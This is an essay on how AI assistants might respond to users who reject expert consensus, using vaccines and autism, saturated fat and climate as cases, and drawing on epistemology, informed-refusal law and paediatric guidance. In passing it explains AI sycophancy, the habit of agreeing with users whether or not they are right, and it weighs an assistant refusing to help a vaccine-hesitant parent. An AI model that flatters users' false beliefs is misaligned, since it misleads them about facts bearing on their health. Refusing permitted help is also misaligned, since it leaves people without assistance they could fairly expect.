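# How AI assistants should treat users who reject expert consensus

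## What happens when a user rejects what experts agree on

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions they would once have taken to a doctor, a librarian or a search engine. Usually the user has no firm view of the answer, and the assistant gives roughly the one a specialist would give. Sometimes, though, the user firmly holds a view that nearly all specialists reject. Developers have to decide in advance how the assistant should respond in such cases, and their decision applies to millions of conversations.

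A parent believes that vaccines cause autism and asks whether to have their child vaccinated.

A man has high LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart attack and stroke. He thinks the standard advice to eat less saturated fat is wrong and asks for a week's meal plan that ignores it, with butter, fatty beef and full-fat cheese.

A third user denies that humans are warming the climate. She asks why recent years have been so hot, and after reading the answer she asks for a letter to a newspaper arguing that the warming is natural.

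The risk falls on the adult himself in the cholesterol case, on a child who has no say in the parent's case, and on strangers in the case of the letter. Such users are not rare. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,904 US adults in August 2026, 13% thought it true that childhood vaccines cause autism and another 19% weren't sure, according to the International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026).

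### What "the consensus" refers to

People use "the consensus" for at least three different things, which mostly coincide and occasionally come apart.

Expert consensus in the strict sense is agreement among the large majority of researchers who study a question. It is a fact about people, and outsiders learn of it from surveys of researchers, reviews of the literature or joint statements. In November 2025, for instance, a coalition of medical, public-health and autism organisations declared that researchers had studied the supposed vaccine link for more than 25 years and that "All have come to the same conclusion", namely that there is none. (That is from the American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025). "All" claims more than a consensus needs, and a statement by organisations isn't a head count of scientists, but it is decent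 evidence of where the profession stands.)

To synthesize the evidence, somebody collects the studies on a question, judges their quality and draws a conclusion, which could in principle surprise researchers in the field. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee did this for autism in the same month. It reviewed 31 studies, published between 2010 and August 2025, on vaccines in general and on thiomersal, a preservative. It also examined the aluminium salts that some vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response, using older studies and a Danish cohort of children born from 1997 to 2018, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*. The committee concluded that vaccines do not cause autism, as it had in 2002, 2004 and 2012, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). Even a large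 single study, such as the one Dolan (2026) reports in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link between MMR vaccine and autism*, is not a synthesis. It adds to the evidence that the next committee will review.

Consensus can also mean the official position, which is what a government agency or professional body states or recommends. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) long said on its webpage *Autism and Vaccines* that studies had shown no link between the two. On 19 November 2025 the agency revised the page, which now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". The WHO committee met eight days later and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism. An instruction to "follow the consensus" is therefore unclear on this question unless it specifies which of the three meanings applies.

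### The disputed claim and the recommendation

A user who rejects expert advice may be rejecting a factual claim, a judgement about what to do given the facts, or both. The claim that saturated fat raises LDL cholesterol, for example, is empirical. A recommendation rests on such claims and also on value judgements about how much risk is worth avoiding and what is worth giving up to avoid it.

Medical guidelines often mark this difference. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle*, which reproduces American Heart Association guidance, recommends replacing saturated and trans fat with unsaturated fat to lower LDL cholesterol and the risk of cardiovascular disease. The recommendation has the highest available grade for strength, but its evidence is graded "B-R", which means moderate-quality evidence from randomised trials. A panel can reasonably make a strong recommendation on moderate evidence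 if the possible benefit is large and the change is cheap and safe. But a person who minds giving up butter more than the panel assumed could reasonably weigh it differently.

How much a user has to weigh about saturated fat depends on their cardiovascular risk. Steen, Klatt and colleagues (2025) reviewed randomised trials of cutting or modifying saturated fat. The American College of Cardiology's *Reducing Saturated Fat May Reduce Mortality, NFMI, Stroke in High-Risk Individuals* (2026) gives the total as 17 trials with 66,337 adults. The review found little or no benefit over five years for people at low risk. For people at high risk, it found important reductions in deaths and major cardiovascular events, especially heart attacks, when polyunsaturated fat replaced saturated fat, though it rated the certainty of that evidence as low to moderate. Five years is short for a disease that develops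 over decades, and one specialist quoted by the Science Media Centre maintained that lower intake helps the whole population, not only people at high risk.

A user who says that "the advice on saturated fat is wrong" could mean several things. If he means that saturated fat has no effect on LDL, the evidence is against him. If he means that cutting it would do little for him over the next few years, he might be right, depending on his age, blood pressure, smoking and other risk factors. High LDL makes him less likely to be right, but it is only one factor. If he means that he would rather eat butter and accept the risk, he hasn't contradicted any researcher. Official bodies also disagree on the limit. The US dietary guidelines for 2025–2030 set it at 10% of daily calories. The American Heart Association sets it below 6%, as Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., Upsets Food Pyramid, Urging Americans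 to Eat More Meat* notes. The US guidelines also list butter and beef tallow among the options for cooking, and the American College of Cardiology's *How Do the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans Measure Up* (2026) criticises them for combining this with the 10% limit.

The assistant also needs to know which vaccines the parent means, because researchers have not studied them all equally. Even the revised CDC text acknowledges that major reviews found, with a high strength of evidence, no association between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, although it then criticizes the studies behind those reviews. Its main argument concerns other infant vaccines. For the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, it cites a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that judged the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal link. A shortage of studies on one vaccine does not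 show that vaccines cause autism, and the WHO committee's broader review found no sign of harm. Still, the evidence supports a confident answer about the MMR vaccine better than an equally confident one about every ingredient and schedule.

To measure how assistants respond to mistaken users, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, label each claim a user makes before they judge the reply. The seven labels are valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable, which covers personal experiences that others can't check. They argue that agreeing with a user is a fault only when the claim calls for correction. Under their scheme, "vaccines cause autism" is invalid, while "my son had a high fever after his last shot" is unverifiable, and an assistant would be wrong to challenge the second as firmly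 as the first.

### What the user is asking for

The same false belief can lie behind very different requests.

- A **factual question** asks what is so. The climate user's question about recent temperatures is one.
- A request for **advice** asks what somebody should do. The parent's question is of this kind, and no answer to it can avoid taking some stand on whether vaccines cause autism.
- A **task** asks for a product, such as the newspaper letter. The user may know perfectly well what the assistant would say about the facts and want the letter anyway.
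- An **action** is something the assistant does on the user's behalf, with access to a browser, an email account or a calendar. It might cancel the child's vaccination appointment, order the week's butter and beef, or send the letter.

The boundaries are not sharp. A meal plan for a man with high cholesterol is a piece of writing, but it also works as advice because he will eat from it. Roughly speaking, the further down the list, the less stands between the assistant's output and its effect on the world. A reader can doubt an answer and an editor can turn down a letter, but cancelling an appointment takes effect at once, and the parent may not look at the matter again for months.

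### Why assistants usually give the expert answer

An assistant has not run any vaccine trials, and in most conversations it doesn't review the studies either. Its answer on vaccines is based on four inputs, which can conflict.

A language model learns what experts think mainly from its training text. Developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across a large collection of books, articles and webpages. This step doesn't check whether the text is true. The model learns the expert view on vaccines because much of the writing on vaccines reports it, and it also learns the dissenting view well enough to write a fluent defence of it on request.

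Next, the developer trains the model on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the chosen one more likely. A second model often does part of the grading, following a written rubric. This training strengthens the expert answer if the graders reward accuracy, but it teaches sycophancy (a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy) if they reward being agreed with. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three collections of human ratings.

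Many assistants also search the web and write their answer from the pages they retrieve, so the answer depends on what those pages contain that day. An assistant that retrieved the CDC's autism webpage in October 2025 would have found a key point denying any link between vaccines and autism. One that retrieves the revised version finds that denial disputed, under a heading that still reads "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk.

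Finally, developers write rules for how the model should handle medical questions, political disputes or requests for persuasive writing. They either train the model on these rules or put them in instructions that it receives before the conversation starts. A company that builds a product on the model can add its own rules.

When an assistant tells the parent that vaccines don't cause autism, it is mostly repeating testimony that has passed through several sources. The answer can still be reliable, since most of what anyone knows about vaccines is testimony. But the assistant's own view is not automatically independent of the experts' view. It comes closer to being independent when the assistant works through the actual studies.

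### Whose evidence fixes what the assistant ought to do

Suppose the assistant has better evidence than the user, and the user doesn't accept it. Philosophers have a standard example for advice between people who know different things. Flood water threatens ten miners, who are all in either shaft A or shaft B. The rescuer doesn't know which shaft they are in and has enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither divides the water so that one drowns.

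Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take it as obvious that she ought to block neither shaft. At even odds, blocking one saves five miners on average, while leaving both open saves nine for certain. Yet she knows that leaving both open is not the best option given all the facts, because blocking the right shaft would save everyone. This "ought" is evidence-relative, meaning that it depends on a stated body of evidence rather than on what would in fact turn out best. It also depends on the stakes as well as the odds. In another of their examples, a driver who is nearly certain that no car is coming still ought not to speed through a blind intersection.

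Now an adviser arrives who knows that the miners are in shaft A. He tells her, "No, you ought to block shaft A." He can see that her conclusion was correct on her evidence, but "no" is still the natural thing to say, and he seems right to say it. Advisers do more than work out what follows from the other person's beliefs. This counts against an assistant that reasons about the child's vaccination purely from the parent's premises.

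The assistant can't simply tell the parent what is best in light of all the facts, because no adviser has all the facts. Kolodny and MacFarlane add a version in which the adviser doesn't know where the miners are either, but understands the water better than the rescuer does. He can see that leaving both shafts open would save all ten or drown all ten, depending on where they are, while if she blocks shaft A, one would die in either case. He tells her to block A because that is the best choice given what he knows, though it isn't the best given all the facts or given what she knew. An assistant advising the parent is in much the same position, with access to far more of the research than the parent has but no guarantee that the research is right.

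If the rescuer has good reason to think the adviser is ill-informed or means harm, she doesn't learn from him where the miners are, and she may even take what he says as a sign that they are in the other shaft. The same can happen when a user who rejects expert consensus, such as a parent who distrusts public-health agencies, hears that "the experts agree." Kolodny and MacFarlane hold that the adviser would still be right to believe that she ought to block shaft A, but that doesn't settle whether telling her so would help.

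So whose evidence fixes what the assistant ought to do? It might be the user's, which can include private evidence such as a child's reaction to an earlier dose. It might be the researchers', or an agency's summary of the research, or everything the assistant can assemble from all of these. Four positions give different answers:

- The assistant should state the expert consensus and base its advice and its work on it, because the agreement of those who study a question is the best guide that either party has.
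- The assistant should work from the user's own view, because the decision belongs to the user and help that ignores what the user believes is not much help.
- The assistant should set out both views and leave the user to judge, either giving them equal room, which risks false balance, or stating how much evidence and expert support each one has.
- The assistant should go by its own reading of the evidence, including where that reading contradicts an official body.

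## The case for stating and acting on the expert consensus

The argument for going by the expert consensus has five steps:

1. The user can't check the science behind most disputed claims, and in most conversations the assistant hasn't checked it either.
2. Both can still tell, fairly reliably, whose word on the matter is worth taking.
3. If nearly all of those people agree, and they reached their views in the right way, their agreement is strong evidence that the claim is true.
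4. Somebody with less evidence and less skill will be right more often by taking the experts' answer than by adjusting it to fit their own views.
5. So the assistant should give every user the experts' answer, and base its advice and its work on it.

Philosophers developed most of this with patients, jurors and voters in mind, well before AI assistants existed. The fourth step is the most controversial.

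### Why most people can't check the science

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburetor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them. He might never manage it for some, such as those about relativity physics, because he struggled with freshman calculus and can't read the papers behind them.

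A parent who asks about vaccines and autism could read a cohort study, which follows a large group of children and compares those who had a vaccine with those who didn't. To judge the study, she would need to know whether the two groups differed in other ways, whether the statistics corrected for that, and how doctors diagnosed autism during those years. A determined parent might learn all this, but she would have to start again on saturated fat, the climate and everything else she has a view on.

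Hardwig argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence herself, as long as she has good reasons to believe that somebody else has it. Anyone who denies this has to accept the strange conclusion that the growth of knowledge makes people less rational, because the more a society knows, the less of it any one member can check.

Researchers depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and the teams measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors couldn't have explained where a given number in the paper came from. A user who says he trusts only what he has checked himself is holding vaccine researchers to a standard that physicists don't meet either.

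Hardwig concludes that a layperson can raise an objection, but only people with the relevant training can say whether it is a good one. She may have to accept that it isn't, even if it still seems good to her. He thinks she can reasonably refuse to defer, though, if she has grounds to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Many people who reject the consensus on vaccines make this kind of charge, so whether they should defer depends largely on whether laypeople can assess it.

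### How an outsider can tell whom to believe

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thinks that novices can often judge which expert to trust. He imagines a novice facing two experts who disagree, and lists five things she can look at: the arguments each one gives, how many other experts agree with each, and each one's credentials, interests and track record.

Track records may be the best way for a novice to judge experts. A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's past answers were right, but some answers become easy to check with time. For example, few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day next century, but anyone outside there on that day will know.

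Experts' interests are easier to look up. Goldman cites work by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) on published reports about new cancer drugs. Of the reports with non-profit funding, 38% had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. So a user has good reason to ask who paid for a vaccine study. But a funder's interests are a reason to doubt only the studies it paid for, and such funding could explain away a consensus only if nearly all the supporting studies had it.

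Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turns ideas like these into a checklist for anyone with a high-school education and access to the web. She ranks people by how close they are to the research, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to the leaders of the field. She lists signs of dishonesty, such as cherry-picked data, and signs that someone avoids answering to other researchers, such as taking an idea to the press before making the case to experts. Anyone can spot another sign without scientific knowledge, which is that someone repeats a claim without replying to the evidence against it. For example, an evolution denier might say that there are no transitional fossils, hear a palaeontologist describe a series of them running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and just repeat that there are none.

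Anderson then tried the checklist on climate change, using only the first few results of a Google search and the pages they prominently linked to. Wikipedia led her to Oreskes's 2004 survey of the peer-reviewed literature, in which 75% of papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25% took no position and none rejected it. The climate user could repeat the exercise in an evening. The parent might have more trouble, because her search could well turn up the revised CDC page. She would have to notice that the page gives one agency's position, then look for reviews and joint statements.

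An assistant with web search can do most of this work in a minute or two. It can tell the parent who ran the studies, who paid for them, which bodies reviewed them and how researchers answered the critics. That gives her much more to go on than being told only that experts agree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether laypeople can settle disputes between experts this way. Even if it's right, a consensus is an easier case, because the user doesn't have to choose between two professors with equally good credentials.

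### When agreement is evidence of truth

People can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. *When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller 2013) takes an example from Beatty (2006). In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed seriously about what doses were safe. They hid their disagreement because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and because they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

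Miller argues that agreement is a good sign of truth when shared knowledge is the best explanation of it. He gives three conditions that together make this likely:

- The researchers use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, so they really are agreeing about the same thing.
- Their agreement rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to point the same way.
- They are socially diverse, which makes it harder to put the agreement down to a shared bias or interest.

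All three are matters of degree, and none requires unanimity. Miller counts the view that HIV causes AIDS as a consensus, even though a few scientists deny it.

The consensus that vaccines don't cause autism rests on varied evidence, since the WHO committee looked at several vaccines and ingredients and found no link for any of them. The diversity of the experts is more arguable. Most people who study vaccine safety work in or near public health, and a critic could say that they all want vaccination rates to stay high. But they work in many countries under different governments and funders, and a researcher who proved a real link would become famous.

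How people came to agree also matters more than how many of them agree. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, which implies that an observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's blind follower repeats whatever the guru says, true or false. Once you know what the guru thinks, agreement from one such follower, or a thousand, adds no evidence.

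Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and any researcher who investigates it gets the right answer 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If one researcher says it's true, the odds become 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. Each further researcher who investigates independently and agrees multiplies the odds by 7/3 again.

Now suppose that each later researcher copies the first one nine times out of ten and otherwise investigates. The probability that a later researcher agrees with the first is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97 if the first is right, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 if the first is wrong. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the first is right by only 0.97/0.93, or about 1.04.

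| Researchers who all say the claim is true | All independent | Later ones copy 90% of the time | Later ones always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 71% | 70% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 77% | 70% |

Agreement among ten researchers who mostly copy others is weaker evidence than agreement between two who don't copy at all. Most real researchers are partly independent. Goldman points out that people in the same field usually share some influences, and five teams that analyse the same faulty dataset haven't made five independent checks. He allows that an outsider may rely on the number of experts who hold a view when almost all of them agree, provided that each is at least slightly reliable and reached their view partly on their own.

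This affects how an assistant should present the consensus to the parent. A coalition of organisations signed the November 2025 statement, but most of them presumably relied on the same research, so the number of signatories adds little evidence. Studies by separate teams of separate groups of children add much more. The assistant's own agreement adds almost nothing, because the assistant learned the answer mainly from what experts had written. For the same reason, the parent wouldn't get three independent opinions by asking three assistants, even if they all agreed.

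### Whether the experts' word should replace the user's own reasons

Suppose the parent accepts that the researchers are trustworthy on this question. She also has reasons of her own: her nephew stopped talking a few weeks after his MMR vaccination, and she has read an article that seemed convincing. She could weigh the researchers' view alongside these reasons, or she could let it settle the question.

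The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends letting expert consensus settle the question. She builds on Joseph Raz, who argued that an order from a legitimate political authority gives people a "pre-emptive" reason to act, one that replaces their other reasons. Zagzebski says the same about belief, in passages quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*. She adds that the reason doesn't depend on what the authority believes. If the researchers had found that vaccines do cause autism, the parent would have had the same kind of reason to believe that, and the assistant should have told her so.

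Raz justifies setting one's own reasons aside on the grounds that people sometimes do better at what those reasons call for by following an authority than by working it out themselves. The same might hold for belief. Suppose experts answer 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a parent accepts their answers on 90 but overrules them on the ten where her own reasons feel strongest. She does as well as the experts only if those ten include all five of their mistakes.

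The nephew's case gives another argument for replacement. Signs of autism often appear at about the age when children have the MMR vaccine, so many children would first show them soon after vaccination even if the vaccine had no effect. Cohort studies deal with this by comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. Researchers have, in effect, already taken cases like the nephew's into account, so the parent counts his case twice if she adds it to their conclusion.

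But expert consensus replaces her reasons only on the question the experts have answered. If her child had a severe allergic reaction to an earlier dose, no cohort study has accounted for that. The reaction is private evidence about whether this child should have another dose, and the assistant should ask about it.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, also accepts pre-emption. He points out that if you tell somebody to believe something on a doctor's authority, you can't also criticise them for failing to weigh all the evidence themselves. But he thinks Zagzebski relies too heavily on the case of political authority. A government can give people a new reason to drive on the left simply by ordering it. Experts can't create reasons for belief like that. They can only pass on good reasons they already have, and if they have none, their word is misleading.

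This is why following the expert consensus differs from repeating what official bodies say. The CDC's new wording is a good reason to doubt the consensus only if good evidence supports that wording.

Other philosophers deny that an authority's reasons should fully replace our own. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) holds that Raz's arguments don't extend to belief. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) raises the case of a layperson who already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. It would be odd for a parent who understands the studies well to discard what she knows because a specialist agrees with her. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes that neither adding an authority's reasons to our own nor replacing ours with them is always right.

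The consensus position requires only a weaker claim than the strict version: reasons the experts have already considered shouldn't change the assistant's answer much. Someone who weighs those reasons alongside the experts' conclusion should also accept this, because the reasons add little once that conclusion is counted.

Deference to experts must also be limited to questions of fact because, as Anderson says, scientists have no special expertise on value judgements. The assistant should tell the man with high cholesterol plainly that saturated fat raises LDL, and should rely on that fact when it advises him about his meals. But he should decide how much risk he is willing to take to eat butter.

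### The same facts for everyone

Most of this would also apply to a family doctor, but a single policy governs an assistant's conversations with millions of people. A doctor who humours a patient about vaccines misleads one family. If a developer trains a model to go along with whatever each user believes, a parent who distrusts vaccines hears that there are serious grounds to suspect them, her neighbour who trusts them hears that there are none, and both think they have consulted the same source.

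The followers of Goldman's guru believe whatever he says, so their agreement is no evidence that he is right. An assistant that agrees with a user whether or not she is right is like one of those followers, and its agreement is just as worthless as evidence. She cannot tell this from the conversation, and may well take the agreement as confirmation from a well-informed source.

An assistant that changes its answers to suit users who reject expert consensus also makes it harder for people to correct each other. Anderson chose the web for her climate test partly because people with rival views answer and link to one another there. She attributes the gap between American opinion and climate science partly to social networks segregated by party. Conversations with an assistant are even more private, so other people who might object to an answer never see it.

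This is a good argument against giving way to users who reject the consensus, but it doesn't favour the consensus over every alternative. An assistant that set out both sides for everyone, or gave everyone its own reading of the evidence, would be just as consistent. Uniformity also means that when the consensus is wrong, every user gets the same wrong answer and fewer people are left to notice the mistake. How much that matters depends on how often expert consensus is wrong. The assistant can limit the damage by saying how strong the agreement is and what it is based on.

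### Understanding, and doing your own research

If a parent believes that vaccines don't cause autism, but only because experts say so, she doesn't understand why it's true. She can't answer a friend's argument, and she may not know what to think when a new vaccine comes out. Hardwig acknowledges that if an eminent physicist told him that a quark is a fundamental particle, he could check the physicist's credentials and still have no idea what the statement meant. He concludes that either people can know things they don't understand, or the knowledge belongs to the community of researchers and not to any one person.

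Helping users understand the evidence is worthwhile, and the assistant can do it without withholding the experts' answer. It can give the answer and then explain how a cohort study works, why the timing of a diagnosis misleads people, and what result would have pointed to a link.

Some users would still rather find out for themselves. Kant made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error, and Levy (2022) remarks in *Do your own research!* that the philosophical tradition and conspiracy theorists both give this advice. Anderson acknowledges that laypeople sometimes know things relevant to a scientific question that scientists have missed. Experts also don't always earn trust. In a newspaper essay, Ballantyne and Dunning cite officials' early advice that people need not wear masks against COVID-19, and they say that experts must show that they are trustworthy and listen seriously to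 objections.

Levy argues that lay research on expert topics is likely to undermine knowledge, and that accepting expert testimony is a far more reliable way to reach the truth. One problem is that good information online is mixed with misinformation and fraud. People often "don't have the wherewithal to distinguish", as Dunning told Social Science Bites (2023).

Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, describe a wider crisis of expertise, in which laypeople dismiss experts and take advice from non-experts, while specialists make public claims about fields that aren't their own. For example, a parent could read for a week and end up trusting a cardiologist about autism. UNC's *Playing the Expert* (2023) calls much of this lay research "epistemic cosplay", because people who think they are doing research are often repeating the arguments of experts they chose using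 poor lay judgement. If so, they still defer to experts but have become worse at choosing them.

Levy suggests a compromise he calls exploratory inquiry. The parent reads about vaccines to understand them better, without expecting to confirm the expert view or refute its rivals. That would suit a curious parent, but it won't satisfy one who suspects the experts are wrong and wants to know whether they are.

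Ballantyne and Dunning's advice to learn how to do your own research before you start is more useful to the parent. She could investigate the researchers before the vaccines, finding out who ran the studies, whether separate teams got the same result and whether anybody answered the critics. She doesn't need a degree in epidemiology for that, and the assistant can help her.

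## The case for working from the user's own view

The man with high cholesterol could read everything the assistant has to say about saturated fat, ask good questions and still want a week's meal plan built on butter, fatty beef and full-fat cheese. People who favour working from the user's view think the assistant should explain the risk once, clearly, and then write the plan he asked for, because it's his body and he bears the risk of a heart attack.

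He also knows things that no cardiologist knows, such as how much he would miss butter and how many diets he has given up on. He came for a meal plan, and if every recipe carries a warning, he will probably stop reading the warnings.

Some clinicians work this way. In *D.C.-area parents seek "vaccine friendly" doctors as practices crack down*, Montgomery (2026) interviewed a nurse practitioner in Northern Virginia whose practice takes no position on vaccines and leaves the decision to parents. "The one thing I never do is tell them what to do," the nurse says.

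An assistant that took this view further would also adopt the user's factual beliefs, and would write a diet plan that assumes butter does nothing to his arteries. Medical ethics has the most developed rules for people who turn down expert advice. Those rules support the user's right to choose his diet, but not telling him that butter is harmless.

### Informed consent and informed refusal

Informed consent means that before a doctor operates on a competent adult, she has to explain the operation, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient has to agree. California's Supreme Court explained the reasons for this in *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972). Patients usually know far less medicine than their doctors and depend on them for information, but an adult of sound mind has the right to decide what happens to his own body. He can't make much use of that right unless the doctor explains his options.

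In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the Supreme Court of California applied the same reasoning to a patient who refused a test. Rena Truman had seen Claude Thomas, a family doctor, for six years. He testified that he often told her she needed a pap smear, which can detect cervical cancer early, and that she refused at least twice because she couldn't afford it. He offered to let her pay later, but she wanted to pay cash. None of this was in her medical records. He never specifically told her what could happen if she went without the test. In October 1969 another doctor found a tumour too advanced to remove, and she died the following July, aged 30.

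Her two children sued. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury that a doctor must explain the risks of refusing a test, and the jury cleared Thomas. The Supreme Court reversed by four votes to three, holding that the jury should have had the chance to consider whether he had a duty to explain the danger and had failed to do so. The court did not find him liable. Even if he had failed in that duty, the children could not have won if the jury thought their mother would have refused the test anyway.

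Thomas argued that a patient who rejects her doctor's advice should have to ask about the consequences herself. The court answered that patients who refuse know no more medicine than patients who agree, so they need the information just as much. He also argued that the danger was remote. The court accepted that Truman had been unlikely to have cancer, but the possible harm was death, and preventing it was the main reason for the test.

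The court required doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, unless it is common knowledge. A doctor who knows that a patient has particular concerns may have to say more. California's model jury instructions still cover the risks of going untreated, and their notes quote the case (Justia, *CACI No. 535. Risks of Nontreatment*).

The children's lawyers had also asked for an instruction that would make a doctor liable simply for not performing the test. The court rejected it because the patient decides which procedures to have. Thomas had told the trial court, "We are not enforcers, we are advisors." He was right, but the court expected an adviser to explain the purpose of the advice.

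His case shows why to "inform once" should include giving the reason. By his own account he brought up the test repeatedly, but he may still have failed his patient because he repeated the recommendation without explaining it. An assistant that adds "experts recommend limiting saturated fat" to all seven days of the meal plan makes the same mistake. It would serve the man better with one short paragraph on what saturated fat does to LDL and what high LDL could do to him.

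The dissenting judges thought doctors would spend most of their day explaining tests to healthy people. Time is a serious constraint in a clinic but hardly matters for an assistant. Users still have limited patience, though, and the court's standard of what a reasonable person would consider significant is a fair guide to what is worth including.

### Patients who don't believe the evidence

Many doctors now go beyond disclosure and practise shared decision-making. The doctor explains what research shows about each option, the patient explains what matters to him, and they choose together. This works well for a man who accepts that butter raises LDL but would rather eat it anyway. It's harder with a man who thinks the research is wrong, because he rejects what the doctor contributes to the decision.

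A patient who distrusts cardiologists is still entitled to refuse treatment. Doctors generally judge competence by whether a patient can understand the information, see how it applies to them, reason about it and state a choice. Ordinary distrust doesn't take that ability away, though a delusion can. If patients had to believe their doctors before they could refuse treatment, those who distrusted their doctors would lose the right to refuse. Informed refusal therefore requires the doctor to give the information in a form the patient can understand, whether or not the patient accepts it.

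Letting people decide for themselves is much more appealing when they accept a risk than when they deny it exists. A man who eats butter knowing it might give him a heart attack has weighed the risk, but a man who thinks there is no risk hasn't weighed anything, and if he falls ill he could fairly say that he never agreed to take one. Medical ethics gives both men the same right to decide, largely because somebody would otherwise have to rule on whose beliefs are good enough.

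A doctor in this position usually looks for the best option the patient will agree to. The man might refuse the standard diet but agree to have his LDL measured again after three months on his own diet. An assistant could suggest the test along with the plan, since he may trust his own result more than a trial.

### What paediatricians do when parents refuse vaccines

The parent's case is less straightforward, because *Cobbs* concerns the right over one's own body and the vaccine would go into a child's. But doctors have a lot of experience with such parents. The current guidance from the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) is *Strategies for Improving Vaccine Communication and Uptake*, a March 2024 report by O'Leary, Opel and colleagues that lapses after five years unless the academy renews it.

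O'Leary and colleagues advise doctors to open by presuming that the child will have the vaccines that are due, with a sentence such as "Sara gets 2 shots today," rather than by asking a neutral question. If the parent hesitates, the doctor answers the concern and repeats the recommendation, or turns to motivational interviewing, a way of talking that draws out people's own reasons to change. In a sample conversation from their report, a parent fears that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The doctor says the choice is the parent's, asks what they have heard, asks permission to share some information, explains that research has found no link, and asks how they would like to proceed.

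This is much more persistent than informing once, and there is some evidence that persistence works. Consultant360's *Vaccine Refusal* describes an observational study in which 47% of parents who initially refused eventually consented when the doctor kept engaging with them. The doctors may have kept going mainly with parents who seemed persuadable, so the figure probably overstates the effect. O'Leary and colleagues cite better evidence from a large trial that randomised whole practices. Doctors in some practices learned to presume that patients would be vaccinated, then to use motivational interviewing with reluctant parents. More of their patients started and completed the course of HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that causes cervical cancer. The trial tested the whole package, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from persistence. Parents may also have consented without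 changing their minds about the facts.

O'Leary and colleagues say doctors can also compromise by spreading vaccines over more visits, if they have first made a reasonable effort to discuss the recommended schedule with the parent and this is the only way to get the child vaccinated.

Some parents refuse all vaccines, and in 2016 the American Academy of Pediatrics first called dismissing such families from a practice "an acceptable option", according to The Hospitalist's *AAP speaks out on dismissal of vaccine-refusing patients, vaccine hesitancy*. The 2024 guidance still allows dismissal, but only after repeated attempts to reach the parents and if milder measures aren't feasible. The practice must notify the family, help them find another doctor and keep providing emergency care, usually for 30 days. In a 2019 survey, 51% of paediatricians said their office had a policy of dismissing families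 who refused the primary vaccines.

Supporters of dismissal argue that vaccination is a small burden on a family and protects others, so it's unfair to enjoy that protection without contributing to it. Opponents point out that the child loses a doctor because of the parent's decision. O'Leary and colleagues found little evidence on whether the threat of dismissal gets more children vaccinated or where dismissed children go for care.

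The equivalent for an assistant would be to refuse to discuss the child's health until the parent agrees to vaccinate. The case for that is much weaker, because a conversation can't spread measles the way a sick child in a waiting room can. The case against it still fully applies, because the parent would take her questions somewhere else, perhaps to a worse source.

Official bodies also disagree more than they did in 2024, when the guidance could assume that the academy and the CDC endorsed the same schedule. The CDC shortened its list of routine childhood vaccines on 5 January 2026. Three weeks later, the academy published a largely unchanged schedule, which a dozen major health and medical organisations endorsed, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *AAP childhood vaccine schedule drives debate about safety and necessity*. A federal judge blocked the CDC's change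 in March, and the government didn't appeal that part of his order, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). When a parent asks what "the recommended schedule" is, the assistant should therefore say whose schedule it means.

### Interfering with people's beliefs for their own good

The user-first view also draws on a more general worry about epistemic paternalism. Philosophers use the term for interfering with how someone gathers evidence or draws conclusions from it, without their consent, in order to improve their beliefs. An epistemic paternalist might keep something from you so that you don't get the wrong idea, much as an ordinary paternalist might make you wear a seat belt so that you don't get hurt.

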